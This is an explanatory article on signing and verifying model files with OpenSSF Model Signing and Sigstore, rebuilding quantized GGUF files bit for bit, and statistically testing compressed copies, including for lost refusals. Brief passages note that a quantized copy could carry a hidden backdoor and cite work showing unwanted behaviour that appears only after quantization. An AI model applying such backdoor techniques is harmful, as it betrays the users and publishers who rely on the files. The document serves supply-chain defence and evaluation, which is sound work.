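A model repository contains several files that have to fit together. If a publisher signed each file separately, someone could combine new weights with an old tokenizer and every signature would still be valid. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) gives this as one reason to sign all the files as a unit.

OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) is a format for doing so. The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, developed it with companies including Google and NVIDIA. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe it as suitable for any model format and size. A publisher's signing program works as follows:

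1. It hashes every file. It can split very large files into pieces and hash them in parallel.
2. It writes a manifest, a list that pairs each file's path with its hash. The list has a fixed layout, so the same files always produce the same manifest.
3. It signs the manifest.
4. It saves the manifest, the signature and the information needed to check them in one additional file, called `model.sig` by default. The model's own files stay as they were.

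The publisher can sign with an ordinary private key, but anyone who steals that key can sign files in the publisher's name. Sigstore, an open-source signing service, avoids long-lived keys. The signer logs in with an existing account, such as a Google or GitHub account, and Sigstore issues a certificate that ties a new key to that account. According to Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*, the certificate is valid just long enough to sign one model. An automated training system can sign under its own identity in the same way.

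Sigstore also records each signature in a public, append-only log. Each entry has a timestamp, so users can confirm years later that the certificate was valid at the time of signing.

To prove that an entry is in the log without sending the whole log, Sigstore uses a Merkle tree, which combines hashes in pairs until only one is left. If $H$ is the hash function and four entries have the hashes $h_1$ to $h_4$, the final hash is

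$$R = H\bigl(H(h_1, h_2),\; H(h_3, h_4)\bigr).$$

A user who has the third entry needs only $h_4$ and $H(h_1, h_2)$ to calculate $R$ and compare it with the log's published value. The signature file includes this proof, which has about 20 hashes for a log with a million entries.

The log doesn't stop anyone from misusing an account, but a company can detect misuse by checking the log for signatures in its name on models it never released. Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), the documentation for the signing program, advises publishers to monitor the log and mentions a monitoring tool still in development.

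### Checking a downloaded model

Suppose a publisher signs a repository of four files, and a user checks it after download. The hashes in this example are invented and shortened to their first four digits.

| File | Hash in the signed manifest | Hash after download |
|---|---|---|
| config.json | 7d1e | 7d1e |
| tokenizer.json | a04b | a04b |
| model-00001-of-00002.safetensors | 3c95 | 3c95 |
| model-00002-of-00002.safetensors | e86f | 19b2 |

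The program first checks the signature on the manifest and the signer's identity. It then hashes the files on the user's disk and compares these hashes with those listed in the manifest. The second weight file doesn't match, so the whole check fails, even if only one byte out of several billion has changed. The failure doesn't show whether an attacker or a faulty download caused the change.

Verification also fails if a file is missing. Red Hat signed a copy of IBM's Granite 3.2 2B model, checked it successfully, deleted `config.json` and checked it again. The program then reported "Signature mismatch". The check also covers added files, and IBM's *Signature verification* tells users to make sure they have not added, removed or modified anything before they run it. The IBM command skips only files belonging to the version-control program Git.

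An attacker could change the manifest to match the altered files, but the publisher's signature would no longer match the manifest. The attacker could then sign the new manifest with another account. That signature would be mathematically valid, so only the identity check would catch it. For this check, the user has to tell the program whose signature to expect. For Granite, this is the account Granite.Preview@ibm.com, confirmed by IBM's login service. If the user copied the expected name from the attacker's page, the program would report "Verification succeeded".

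An attacker can delete a signature more easily than forge one. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (Kliukovkin, 2026) therefore argues that a server must refuse to load a model if the signature is missing or the program that checks it crashes. Only displaying a warning gives no protection against an attacker who controls the storage.

An old version of a model also passes the signature check, because its signature remains valid after the publisher releases a replacement. Kliukovkin notes that an attacker could use this to bring back a version with a known fault. Users could also load a faulty old version by accident. For example, a signed GGUF file made before llama.cpp's maintainers fixed their converter in 2024 would still verify, even if it lacked the pre-tokenizer entry. Users who need a particular version can compare the file's hash with one they recorded earlier.

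### Who signs and who checks

Since March 2025, NVIDIA has signed all the models it publishes in its NGC catalogue, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. A badge marks the signed models, which include Meta's Llama 3.1, and users can check them with NVIDIA's public certificate and the OpenSSF program. NVIDIA signs models just before publishing them, so its signature on Llama 3.1 shows which files NVIDIA put in the catalogue but doesn't show that they match Meta's release.

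IBM signs all the Granite 4.0 checkpoints it publishes on Hugging Face, though it still describes the feature as experimental in its instructions. Red Hat gives customers a command for checking a Granite 3.1 model packaged as a signed container image, which a server can load as a unit.

Signatures were very rare on Hugging Face in 2023. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024) counted about 1,240 signed uploads among 2.02 million that year, or 0.06%. On Maven Central, a Java software repository that requires signatures, the share was 97.1%, which suggests that publishers sign when a repository requires it. Hugging Face recorded the signers' public keys but did not publish them, so the researchers couldn't find out why some signatures were invalid. The count predates OMS, so Hugging Face's share may be higher today.

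There is less evidence on how often users check. In *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026) examined 1,156 Python files from 817 software projects that refer to models a security scanner had flagged as unsafe. None of the recurring patterns they found in how the code handled these models included a hash or signature check. When the code tested a condition before loading a model, the condition was usually practical, such as whether a copy was already on the disk.

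Nguyen and colleagues found 22.1% of the 16,977 flagged models in at least one project, which shows that a public warning isn't enough to make developers add a check. These results don't give the rate of checking among all users, because developers who check signatures may also be more likely to avoid flagged models, and a company could check its downloads with a separate program that doesn't appear in the code.

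Repositories could check signatures for users. Sigstore's developers designed their library so that sites such as Hugging Face and Kaggle could verify a model's signature at upload and display the result on the model's page. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025) reports that PyTorch Hub, which loads models from GitHub, does no automatic security scanning or integrity checking. According to Kliukovkin, enforcing signature checks when a server downloads a model was still a manual process in July 2026. Red Hat distributes an add-on that checks signatures on servers managed with Kubernetes, a system for running programs across many machines, but administrators have to set it up for each group of programs. Kliukovkin has proposed building the check into KServe, a platform for running models on Kubernetes, and the proposal was under review.

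Hashing takes little extra time if the program does it during the download. Kliukovkin timed it with 140 GB of random data, the size of a 70-billion-parameter model at 16 bits:

| Method | Time for 140 GB | Extra time |
|---|---|---|
| Download only | 2,220 seconds | |
| Hash during the download | 2,220 seconds | Under 0.1% |
| Hash after the download | 3,407 seconds | 53% |

The separate check takes so long because the computer has to read the whole file from disk again. For a 14 GB model, which fits in the test machine's memory, the check added only 7%. The test measured hashing but not the signature check, which takes the same time whatever the model's size.

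The timing of a check also matters, because someone could alter a file after it passes. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI, recommends verifying a model as close as possible to when a program loads it. OpenSSF says developers should also check a model before using it to make another one. A volunteer who follows this advice would check the developer's signature before quantizing the weights.

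A hash of the model's files doesn't cover the software that runs them. The same deepseek-coder files from TheBloke did much better on an Apple GPU than on an NVIDIA one. *Modelstamp* (Dhekne, 2026) presents a library that records details of the software environment alongside the file's hash and checks both before loading the model. A mismatch in the environment details means that the environment has changed, which may or may not affect the model's answers.

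### Inventories and lifecycle records

A manifest lists a model's files but not how they were made. A bill of materials, which is an inventory of a product's components, can add some of this information. CycloneDX, a standard for software inventories, has a version for machine learning. The entry for a compressed copy could name its source model, so that a company could find every copy affected by a fault in that source.

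The inventory's reliability depends on the person who fills it in. In *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle*, Sharif (2026) objects that CycloneDX and the similar standard SPDX describe a model's ancestry without cryptographic verification. Sharif proposes a chain of signed records, from the training data to each answer the model gives. Each record contains the hash of the one before it, so replacing an earlier record breaks the chain.

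The proposal is a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets internet standards. It is one person's work and not an IETF standard, and the March 2026 version was due to expire on 2 October. Its record for a quantized model includes:

- the hash and signature of the source weights
- the hash of the quantized file
- the quantization method, such as Q4_K_M
- the name and hash of the quantization program
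- the largest error and the average squared error in each layer

A verifier could reject a file whose errors are unusually large for its format, but someone would have to recalculate the errors rather than rely on the signed record. The draft's sample record lists a largest error of 0.0012 and an average squared error of 0.00003 for the same layer. These can't both be right, because if no error exceeds 0.0012, the average squared error can't exceed $0.0012^2 = 0.00000144$. The numbers are probably placeholders, but a signature on that record would still verify.

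Even accurate records would leave out some of what determines a quantized file. Liu and Tsai found that OMS, CycloneDX's machine-learning inventory and Sharif's draft do not require publishers to tie a file to the importance matrix used to make it. An OMS signature may cover an importance matrix in the same repository, but this shows only that the publisher released both files. The hash of the quantization program identifies one build but does not provide the information needed to make an equivalent one for another type of computer. Liu and Tsai also warn that a small, targeted change to the weights could stay within the error limits.

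### Two valid signatures and no link

Suppose a developer signs the 16-bit weights of a model. A volunteer downloads them, makes a Q4_K_M copy and signs it, as the Coalition for Secure AI advises anyone who quantizes a model to do. A user then checks both signatures and finds them valid.

The developer's signature confirms that the 16-bit files are the ones the developer released. The volunteer's confirms the same for the 4-bit file. But the 4-bit file has a completely different hash from any file in the developer's manifest, as it would if the volunteer had started from another model. The user would get the same two results in each of these cases:

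| What the volunteer quantized | Developer's signature | Volunteer's signature |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's signed weights | Valid | Valid |
| An earlier version, by mistake | Valid | Valid |
| Weights with a hidden backdoor | Valid | Valid |

The volunteer could also sign a statement that includes the hash of the source weights. The Coalition for Secure AI calls this a provenance claim. The signature doesn't prove that the claim is true, but it makes the volunteer accountable, because users who discover that the claim is false can stop trusting the volunteer.

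Signed test results have the same weakness. The Coalition for Secure AI says a signed record can assure users that a model scored above a threshold, but the signature proves only who reported the score. Ollama's failed Q2_K file of Qwen2.5-Coder-3B could also carry a valid signature.

To confirm where the 4-bit file came from, someone has to quantize the developer's weights again and compare the result with the volunteer's file.

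## Rebuilding a compressed file from its source

Re-derivation means repeating a compression from its stated inputs and comparing the result bit for bit with the published file. A match shows that those inputs produce the file, so users don't have to trust the publisher's claim. The most detailed evidence on how well this works comes from a 2026 preprint by Liu and Tsai, who surveyed popular files on Hugging Face and tried to rebuild some of them.

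### Reproducible software builds

Programmers write source code, which other people can read and check, and a compiler turns it into the binary that users run. Users normally have to trust that the binary came from that source code. A build is reproducible if anyone who compiles the same code gets identical bytes. Debian, a version of the Linux operating system, tests this by building each package twice under different conditions. Liu and Tsai report that over 96% of the packages in one Debian release passed.

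Two builds often differ for trivial reasons, such as a date or a folder name that the compiler copied into the binary. In *Bug#1113813*, Reinholdtsen (2026) pointed out that Debian's tests still flagged its llama.cpp package because of the manual page for llama-bench, a program that measures speed. Kastner (2026), who maintains the package, replied that llama-bench reads its options with separate code, which an earlier fix had missed. A manual page doesn't affect how a program runs, so a packager can make its text the same everywhere.

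Other differences lie in the program itself. A compiler can tailor a program to the processor of the computer that compiles it, and llama.cpp's build instructions used to enable this even when someone wanted a reproducible build. *Avoid -march=native when reproducible build is wanted* (bmwiedemann, 2025), which came out of work on another Linux version, openSUSE, changed that, and llama.cpp's maintainers accepted the change. It helps people check the llama.cpp program, but it doesn't ensure that two unaltered copies built for different types of processor will quantize a model in the same way.

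### The inputs to a quantized file

Liu and Tsai write a quantized file $Q$ as the output of a transformation $T$ with five inputs:

$$Q = T(W, \theta, C, M;\, E)$$

| Input | What it contains | Where someone rebuilding a GGUF file can look for it |
|---|---|---|
| $W$ | Source weights | The publisher's 16-bit GGUF file or the developer's checkpoint |
| $\theta$ | Recipe | The quantization label, and the list of tensor formats in the file's header |
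| $C$ | Importance matrix, if the publisher used one | A separate file, which some publishers provide |
| $M$ | Tokenizer, chat template and other metadata | The published file |
| $E$ | Build environment: llama.cpp release, compiler, processor type and compiler settings | The model's page, which sometimes names the release |

The label alone may not identify the recipe, because publishers can override llama.cpp's standard formats.

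In most of their work, Liu and Tsai start from the publisher's 16-bit GGUF file and copy the metadata from the published quantized file. Such a rebuild checks only the rounding. If the publisher had altered the chat template, the rebuild would contain the same altered template. Tracing a file back to the developer also requires repeating the conversion from the developer's checkpoint to the 16-bit GGUF file.

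### What 198 popular repositories disclose

Liu and Tsai took the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face in August 2026. Two contained no GGUF weights, which left 198 repositories from 61 publishers. They chose one file from each, preferably a Q4_K_M, and downloaded only the first 8 to 16 MB, where GGUF stores the metadata.

Their protocol required obtainable source weights, records of the quantization program's version and the build environment, and an obtainable importance matrix if the publisher had used one. No repository provided all four.

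| What Liu and Tsai could find | Repositories out of 198 |
|---|---|
| Source weights and any importance matrix | 148 |
| The same, with a full-precision GGUF file in the repository itself | 111 |
| The llama.cpp release, on the model's page | 19 |
| The compiler, processor type or relevant compiler setting | 0 |
| Everything the protocol required | 0 |

The figure of 148 is an upper limit. It includes repositories whose listed base model has public weights, but if the publisher quantized a fine-tuned version of that model, the base model's weights differ from the ones quantized. It also includes files that show no trace of an importance matrix, although publishers can use one and then remove the trace.

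The result of zero was partly guaranteed because GGUF has no standard field for the llama.cpp release or the build environment. Liu and Tsai therefore searched all 198 model pages for the missing details. Of the 19 pages that named a release, 18 came from two publishers. Sixty pages mentioned hardware such as Apple's processors, but only in connection with running the model. For 12 of the pages, Liu and Tsai also instructed language models to look for evidence that the file could be verified. One page gave some of the build options, but none gave enough information to verify the file.

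This measures what publishers disclosed, not whether the files can be reproduced. Someone can guess a likely environment, rebuild the file and see whether it matches. A wrong guess may produce a mismatch even if the publisher was honest, but a match is convincing even if the settings were guessed. Patodiya's rebuilds of Ollama's Qwen files matched in every tensor, although Ollama had not published a build record. Liu and Tsai reproduced three of the 198 selected files from disclosed inputs by using the right type of processor. They did not try most of the others, so the share of reproducible files is unknown.

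For some files, the environment may not matter. Of the 198 files, 154 used formats for which llama.cpp searches for the best scale, and Liu and Tsai found that environments change the result of this search. The other 44 included files in simpler formats such as Q8_0, unquantized files and some files in custom formats.

### Why two honest rebuilds can differ

Because computers round after each operation, the way a program carries out a calculation can change the result. The scale search contains many calculations of the form $a \times b + c$. A processor can multiply, round, add and round again. Many processors can also do both steps in one fused operation and round only at the end. If the processor keeps only three digits, the values $a = 1.23$, $b = 4.56$ and $c = -5.60$ give these results:

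| Method | Product | Final result |
|---|---|---|
| Separate operations | 5.6088, rounded to 5.61 | 0.01 |
| Fused operation | 5.6088, not yet rounded | 0.0088 |

The fused result is more accurate, and the other is about 14% too large. Real programs keep more digits, so the difference is usually tiny, but it can still change which of two scales is chosen when they score almost the same.

Suppose the program is choosing between scales of 0.0571 and 0.0572, and the block contains a weight of 0.0857. Dividing the weight by the first scale gives 1.501, which rounds to the code 2. Dividing it by the second gives 1.498, which rounds to 1. The restored weight is then 0.1142 or 0.0572. Both are off by 0.0285, so this weight favors neither scale. If the rest of the block is nearly tied as well, a difference in the last digit of the calculated error can change which scale the program chooses. Two builds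 will then store different scales and different codes for this weight, even though both followed the recipe correctly.

Whether a program uses fused operations depends on the compiler and the processor. The basic version of x86-64, the processor type in most PCs and servers, doesn't include them, so a program compiled to run on any x86-64 computer performs the steps separately. Arm64 processors, including Apple's, have them, and the Clang compiler uses them by default. *FP_CONTRACT OFF*, a developer's note from the French research institute Inria, warns that a compiler may also fuse operations when it tailors a program to the local processor. It suggests the compiler setting `-ffp-contract=off` to prevent this.

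Developers of unrelated software have had the same problem. *Resolve #883 "Compiler floating-point operation optimizations causing non-BE behaviour"*, from the mobile-phone standards body 3GPP, reports that Apple's version of Clang began fusing operations by default in version 14. An audio program for 3GPP then produced slightly different output after developers reorganized its code. They fixed it with the same setting.

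Liu and Tsai quantized the same 16-bit file of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on an Apple M4 computer and an x86-64 Linux computer, using the same llama.cpp release and no importance matrix. They tested four formats, Q4_K_M, Q5_K_M, IQ4_XS and Q8_0. Each computer's output was identical in all ten runs, but the two computers' files matched only for Q8_0, which doesn't use the scale search used for the other three. With fused operations turned off, the files matched for all four formats.

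The metadata was identical and only the quantized weights differed, so the usual fix of removing dates and folder names can't help. About 0.22% of the weights in the Q4_K_M file changed, most by much less than one step on the grid. The share of differing bytes was higher for the versions of the model with 7 and 14 billion parameters, though Liu and Tsai measured those only on the Apple computer, by switching the setting on and off.

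Turning off fused operations had little effect on quality in the one model tested. It raised the Q4_K_M file's perplexity from 10.744 to 10.750, a 0.06% increase that is too small to distinguish from chance. No other tasks were tested.

### Whether llama.cpp has adopted the setting

The fix came from the developer of ggufpacker, a tool that packages the inputs for rebuilding GGUF files, who proposed it to the llama.cpp project in July 2026 and had already reported both the differences and their cause. Liu and Tsai reproduced those findings independently. In September, the proposal was still awaiting a decision, and llama.cpp did not use the setting by default.

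ggml-org's *llama.cpp v1.0.0* (2026) has since announced a major version of the project, on 13 November. The quantization code is part of ggml, the library llama.cpp runs on. The overview in ggml-org's *Release v1.0.0* for ggml leads with the removal of outdated functions, support for FP8 and faster calculation. That overview doesn't establish whether the maintainers have adopted the proposal, so a publisher who wants reproducible files should explicitly turn off fused operations and record that they did.

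### Rebuilding eight published files

Liu and Tsai then tried to reproduce files that people actually download. They chose four of bartowski's repositories because this volunteer discloses more than most. Each repository contained a full-precision GGUF file, an importance matrix and files in Q4_K_M and Q8_0, and its page listed the llama.cpp release.

They first used only the information on the page and llama.cpp's standard recipe for each label. This reproduced one of the eight files, the Q8_0 version of Qwen2.5-7B. They then gave every tensor the format listed in the published file's header. The table shows how many tensors matched.

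| Published file | Tensors in file | x86-64, standard recipe | x86-64, publisher's recipe | arm64, publisher's recipe | arm64, publisher's recipe, fusing off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B, Q4_K_M | 335 | 260 | 335 | 193 | 335 |
| Qwen3.5-2B, Q4_K_M | 335 | 260 | 335 | 193 | 335 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, Q4_K_M | 441 | 341 | 441 | 252 | 441 |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B, Q8_0 | 335 | 299 | 335 | 334 | 334 |
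| Qwen3.5-2B, Q8_0 | 335 | 299 | 335 | 334 | 334 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, Q8_0 | 441 | 393 | 441 | 441 | 441 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Q8_0 | 339 | 339 | 339 | 339 | 339 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Q4_K_M | 339 | 170 | 170 | 141 | 141 |

With the right recipe, seven of the eight files matched on x86-64, where the compiler already kept the operations separate. On arm64, five matched after Liu and Tsai turned off fusing. They compared only the tensors because the quantization program writes the importance matrix's local file path into the metadata, so hashes of the whole files could differ even when the tensors matched.

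The labels on bartowski's Qwen3.5 files left out many of the choices made in quantizing them. In each Q4_K_M file, bartowski had used different formats from the standard recipe for between 75 and 100 tensors, keeping some at 32 bits and storing others in five, six or eight bits. Liu and Tsai tried to rebuild all 23 quantized versions of the 0.8-billion-parameter model in the repository. They reproduced none of them from the labels alone and all 23 from the full recipes. For IBM's Granite 4.2 3B, which bartowski had quantized with a newer release, the standard Q4_K_M recipe matched 263 of the 363 tensors, and bartowski's own recipe matched every one.

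The two Q8_0 files that failed on arm64 each had one mismatched tensor, which contained blocks where every weight was zero. Dividing zero by a scale of zero has no defined result, and the two processor types stored different codes for it. The restored weights are still equal, because both codes are multiplied by a scale of zero. But the files differ bit for bit, so the record has to include the processor type unless llama.cpp's developers make the program handle such blocks the same way on every processor.

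The one complete failure was the Q4_K_M version of Qwen2.5-7B, made with an older llama.cpp release that tailored its quantization code to the local processor. Liu and Tsai tried six combinations of computer, compiler and setting, and the best matched only half the tensors. A smaller Qwen2.5 model from the same period gave a similar result. Four honest rebuilds produced three different files, none of which matched bartowski's. Without a record of the original environment, nobody can tell from such a mismatch whether the publisher did something wrong.

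The earlier step, converting the developer's checkpoint to a 16-bit GGUF file, caused less trouble. Liu and Tsai tested it on that smaller model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. The converter named on the page reproduced bartowski's published file exactly, including its metadata. A newer converter produced the same tensors but different metadata. Liu and Tsai could therefore trace this model's 16-bit file back to Qwen's release, but not the 4-bit file that users download.

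These results come from one publisher's files, mostly of Qwen models. Many of the other surveyed repositories provide less information, so rebuilding their files would probably take more guesswork.

### The importance matrix that did not match

In these rebuilds, Liu and Tsai used bartowski's importance matrices. They also tried to recalculate the one for Qwen3.5-0.8B, using the same weights, the llama.cpp release named on the page and a calibration text whose hash matched the original's.

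The new matrix had the same 186 entries as the published one, and each entry covered the same number of tokens, but none contained exactly the same values. The values typically differed from the published ones by about 0.0055% on both the arm64 and the x86-64 computer. The matrices made on the two computers also differed from each other by about 0.0022%. Turning off fused operations made no difference on arm64.

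An importance matrix contains averages over thousands of tokens, and the order of the additions affects how a long sum is rounded. Liu and Tsai suspect that bartowski's computer added the numbers in a way they didn't test. A GPU might do so, but they used only ordinary processors.

Even differences this small changed the quantized file. When Liu and Tsai replaced the published matrix with their own and kept everything else the same, 141 of the 335 tensors changed. A publisher who wants others to be able to check a calibrated file therefore has to provide the matrix and its hash, not just the name of the calibration text.

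### A signed manifest and independent rebuilders

Liu and Tsai propose that whoever quantizes a model should sign a record of how they did it, in addition to the finished file. The scheme would work as follows:

1. The publisher signs a manifest with the hashes of the source weights, importance matrix and metadata, the format of every tensor, the llama.cpp release, the processor type and the compiler setting.
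2. Independent rebuilders download these inputs, check their hashes, repeat the quantization and compare the result with the published file.
3. Each rebuilder signs a report of a match or mismatch and adds it to a public, append-only log.
4. Users look up their file in the log and don't have to rebuild anything themselves.

If the recorded inputs allow only one result, one honest rebuilder can expose a file that does not follow from its manifest. If honest builds can produce several results and rebuilders know all of them, they can accept a file that matches any one. Nobody knew the full set for the older Qwen2.5 files. Statistical similarity cannot replace an exact match, because a deliberate change may be small enough to look like a rounding difference from an honest build.

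Much of the tooling already exists. ggufpacker repeats quantizations on different computers and publishes signed results for the files it packages. SLSA, a standard for recording how software was built, has general fields that could hold an importance matrix and the build settings. Liu and Tsai add to this by identifying what a manifest for a GGUF file must contain, based on the details that made their own rebuilds succeed or fail.

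A rebuilder could save time by checking only a random sample of the file. Suppose a file has $N$ superblocks, each with 256 weights, and someone has altered $m$ of them. The probability that a sample of $k$ superblocks includes at least one altered superblock is

$$P = 1 - \frac{\binom{N-m}{k}}{\binom{N}{k}} \approx 1 - e^{-km/N}.$$

The approximation holds when the sample is a small part of the file. A model with seven billion parameters has about 27 million superblocks. If 100 of them are altered, a rebuilder has to check about 810,000 superblocks, or 3%, for a 95% chance of finding at least one of them. If only one is altered, the rebuilder has to check 95% of the file. The rebuilder also has to confirm that the source weights are genuine, which means downloading all 14 GB if the whole source file has a single hash. Liu and Tsai therefore recommend a full rebuild where possible.

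Liu and Tsai suggest trusted hardware as a fallback when rebuilding may not produce an identical file. Some processors have a protected area, called a trusted execution environment, that can sign a statement of which program ran on which inputs. A publisher could run the quantization there and release the statement with the file. This could suit GPTQ and AWQ copies, which publishers usually make on GPUs and which may differ between machines. Liu and Tsai did not test GPTQ, AWQ or the trusted hardware. Users would have to trust the chip's security, and the statement would show that an approved program had run but not that the program was correct.

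### What an exact match leaves unchecked

An exact match shows that the publisher followed the manifest, but the publisher may have chosen poor inputs. Patodiya's rebuilds reproduced files that couldn't solve a single programming task. A hash of the importance matrix shows which matrix the publisher used, but not whether the choice was sensible.

The problem can also be in the source weights. *Mind the Gap* demonstrates for GGUF files that someone can prepare a model so that unwanted behaviour appears only after quantization. An exact rebuild will reproduce that behaviour.

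## Testing a compressed copy before use

A compressed copy can match its rebuild exactly and still behave differently from the source model. A user who has both the source and the copy can give them the same prompts and compare the answers. Some answers will differ even between two runs of the source, so the user needs to know how many do before attributing any additional differences to compression.

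### How much the source varies on its own

Even with greedy decoding, running the source on a different computer or with a different program can change some of its answers. The batch, the group of requests that a server processes together, can also change them. On a busy server, a user's answer can therefore depend on what other people asked at the same time.

The preprint *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison* (Blagojevich and Sunderland, 2026) compares several of these effects with the effect of quantization. It covers Clef-flash (9 billion parameters) and Clef (27 billion), two Cloudflare models that choose one option from a fixed list. Each model answered the same 2,400 questions on one type of NVIDIA machine. The table shows how many choices changed.

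| What changed between the two runs | Clef-flash | Clef |
|---|---|---|
| llama.cpp restarted, 16-bit | 0 | 0 |
| vLLM restarted, 16-bit | 0 | 4 |
| vLLM restarted, FP8 | 5 | 0 |
| vLLM restarted, NVFP4 | 20 | 22 |
| Python library replaced by llama.cpp or vLLM, 16-bit | 6–8 | 13–16 |
| Batch of 8 instead of 1, 16-bit | 8 | 15 |
| Different GPU routine for some layers, 16-bit | 10 | 14 |
| 16-bit replaced by Q8_0 | 21 | 25 |
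| 16-bit replaced by FP8 | 51 | 39 |
| 16-bit replaced by Q4_K_M | 139 | 84 |
| 16-bit replaced by NVFP4 | 139 | 136 |

The 4-bit copies changed far more choices than any restart or change of software. The Q8_0 copy changed about as many as restarting the NVFP4 copy in vLLM did. But the Q8_0 copy ran in llama.cpp, where restarting the 16-bit model changed nothing, so restart noise probably doesn't explain its 21 and 25 changes. A noise measurement for one program and format may not apply to another.

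One repeat may not be enough. When Blagojevich and Sunderland started Clef's NVFP4 copy a third time, the second and third runs differed on only 4 questions, while each differed from the first on 22. They could not determine why. The first run had prepared its GPU code from scratch and included a longer list of questions, and either difference could have contributed.

The source and the copy should run in the same program, because the effects of changing the program and compressing the model aren't additive. Clef-flash's FP8 copy differed from the 16-bit model on 51 questions when both ran in vLLM, but on 47 when the 16-bit model ran in the Python library. For a GGUF copy, the user can convert the source to a 16-bit GGUF file and run both in llama.cpp.

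These measurements come from two related models on one device, with few restarts, and other set-ups can vary more. Blagojevich and Sunderland cite a study in which the choice of program alone changed benchmark scores by up to 16.6 points. They also cite work by Patodiya on prefix caching, which saves time by reusing earlier calculations when prompts begin with the same text. In that work, repeated runs were identical with caching off, but with it on they diverged in 37.4% of multi-step tasks at 16 bits and 82.5% at Q4_K_M.

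### "Statistically lossless" quantization

Developers of open models often recommend settings that pick tokens partly at random, which makes the source model's own benchmark results vary by about 1%. Helcig and colleagues use this variation as a standard for compression. They call a compressed copy "statistically lossless" if its results stay within that range, even though its weights and some of its answers have changed.

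They define two versions of the standard. A task-lossless copy keeps its benchmark accuracy within the source's sampling variation, and in practice they aim for at least 99% of the source's average score. A distribution-lossless copy has nearly the same next-token probabilities. To measure this, they use the expected acceptance rate, which is the probability that the two models share, averaged over $T$ positions:

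$$\text{EAR} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_t \sum_v \min\bigl(p_t(v),\,q_t(v)\bigr).$$

If the sum covers the whole vocabulary, the EAR equals 1 minus the total variation, so a total variation of 0.04 gives an EAR of 0.96. Helcig and colleagues count only the source's ten most likely tokens at each position. They require an EAR of about 0.99, though they accepted 0.985 for some models.

The four main models tested needed 3.3 to 4.7 bits per weight to be task-lossless and 5.0 to 6.6 to be distribution-lossless. The choice between the two standards can affect running costs. On school mathematics problems, the task-lossless copy of Qwen3-8B wrote 2.2% more reasoning text than its source, while the distribution-lossless copy wrote no more.

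Even the stricter standard allows visible changes. When the distribution-lossless copy of Qwen3-8B was run on replies generated by the source, it ranked a different token first at 1.9% of positions. Its average benchmark score was 99.3% of the source's, but on one knowledge test it scored 2.3 points lower. A user who cares about a particular ability still has to test it.

### Setting up the comparison

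A user can compare the two files as follows:

1. Collect separate sets of prompts for the intended task, for refusals and for long outputs. The refusal prompts should include harmful requests and harmless ones that resemble them, with separate counts for each.
2. Write down the largest acceptable loss for each set before seeing any results.
3. Run the source several times, restarting the program in between, and count how many results change. Do the same with the copy.
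4. Run the source and the copy on the same prompts, with the same program, chat template, system prompt, length limit and settings for picking tokens.
5. Score both with the same method and record the result for each prompt, not just the totals.

Test prompts should come from the user's own work where possible. In *Sirius-Tiamat*, Khan and Tiwari (2026) compressed a 421-million-parameter decision model called Laya. Rounding its weights to four bits changed 4.3% of its decisions on questions like those in its training data and 21.4% on questions from public benchmarks. Laya did little better than chance on the benchmark questions, so many of its original choices were probably close calls. A test with only familiar questions would have understated how often the copy differs from its source.

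The scoring method can affect a model's test score more than compression does. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, a single-author preprint, Singh (2026) rescored the same text from a 16-bit model, changing only the rule for extracting the final answer, and the model's score on school mathematics rose from 23.2% to 56.6%. A strict extraction rule could also count a compressed copy's correct answers as wrong if the copy phrases them slightly differently from the source.

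Kadadekar found that a copy can lose refusals while its quality score holds, so refusals need their own test set. For long outputs, tests should record whether each reply is correct, how long it is, and whether it reached the length limit. Otherwise, a copy that solves the same problems but writes 40% more text would look equivalent to the original.

A user who tests ten copies and keeps the best should test that copy again on new prompts. Its high score may be partly luck, and the user can't detect this with the original prompts because they chose the copy for doing well on them.

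### Example: 15 lost refusals and 5 gained

Suppose a user gives 200 harmful requests to both models. The copy answers 15 that the source refused, and refuses 5 that the source answered:

| | Copy refuses | Copy answers |
|---|---|---|
| **Source refuses** | 165 | 15 |
| **Source answers** | 5 | 15 |

The source refused 180 requests and the copy 170, so the refusal rate fell by 5 points. To judge whether chance could explain this, the user can apply McNemar's test, which looks only at the 20 requests where the models differ. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) explains the exact version. If neither model tends to refuse more than the other, each changed result is equally likely to be a loss or a gain, like a coin toss. The probability of a split at least as uneven as 15 to 5, in either direction, is

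$$p = 2\sum_{k=15}^{20}\binom{20}{k}\left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^{20} \approx 0.041.$$

This is below the usual threshold of 0.05, so the result is evidence that the copy refuses less often. Random variation between runs would change some individual results, but on average it should change about as many in each direction.

The test needs the result for each request. Someone with only the totals, 180 and 170, might treat them as coming from two unrelated sets of requests and get a p-value of about 0.13. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) warn against this mistake in *When LLMs get significantly worse*. If two models each answer about half the questions correctly and disagree on 10% of them, ignoring the pairing makes the uncertainty look about 2.2 times as large as it is. Using paired results from several benchmarks, Kübler and colleagues detected a drop of only 0.79 points in Llama 3.1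 8B after quantizing its KV cache and attention calculation.

They recommend a one-sided test, which looks only for losses. In the refusal example it gives a p-value of 0.021, but the user has to choose a one-sided test before seeing which way the results went. The user should also plan for the number of tests. With three independent tests and a threshold of 0.05 for each, the chance of at least one false alarm is 14%. A common correction divides the threshold by three, to 0.017, and neither p-value would then be significant.

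### Why "no significant difference" does not show equivalence

Suppose the copy had lost 12 refusals and gained 8. McNemar's test then gives a p-value of 0.50, which is no evidence of a difference. But the test might simply have been too small to detect one. A confidence interval shows which differences the data leave open. If $n$ is the number of prompts, $d$ the net loss as a share of them and $c$ the share of results that changed, an approximate 90% interval is

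$$d \pm 1.645\sqrt{\frac{c-d^2}{n}}.$$

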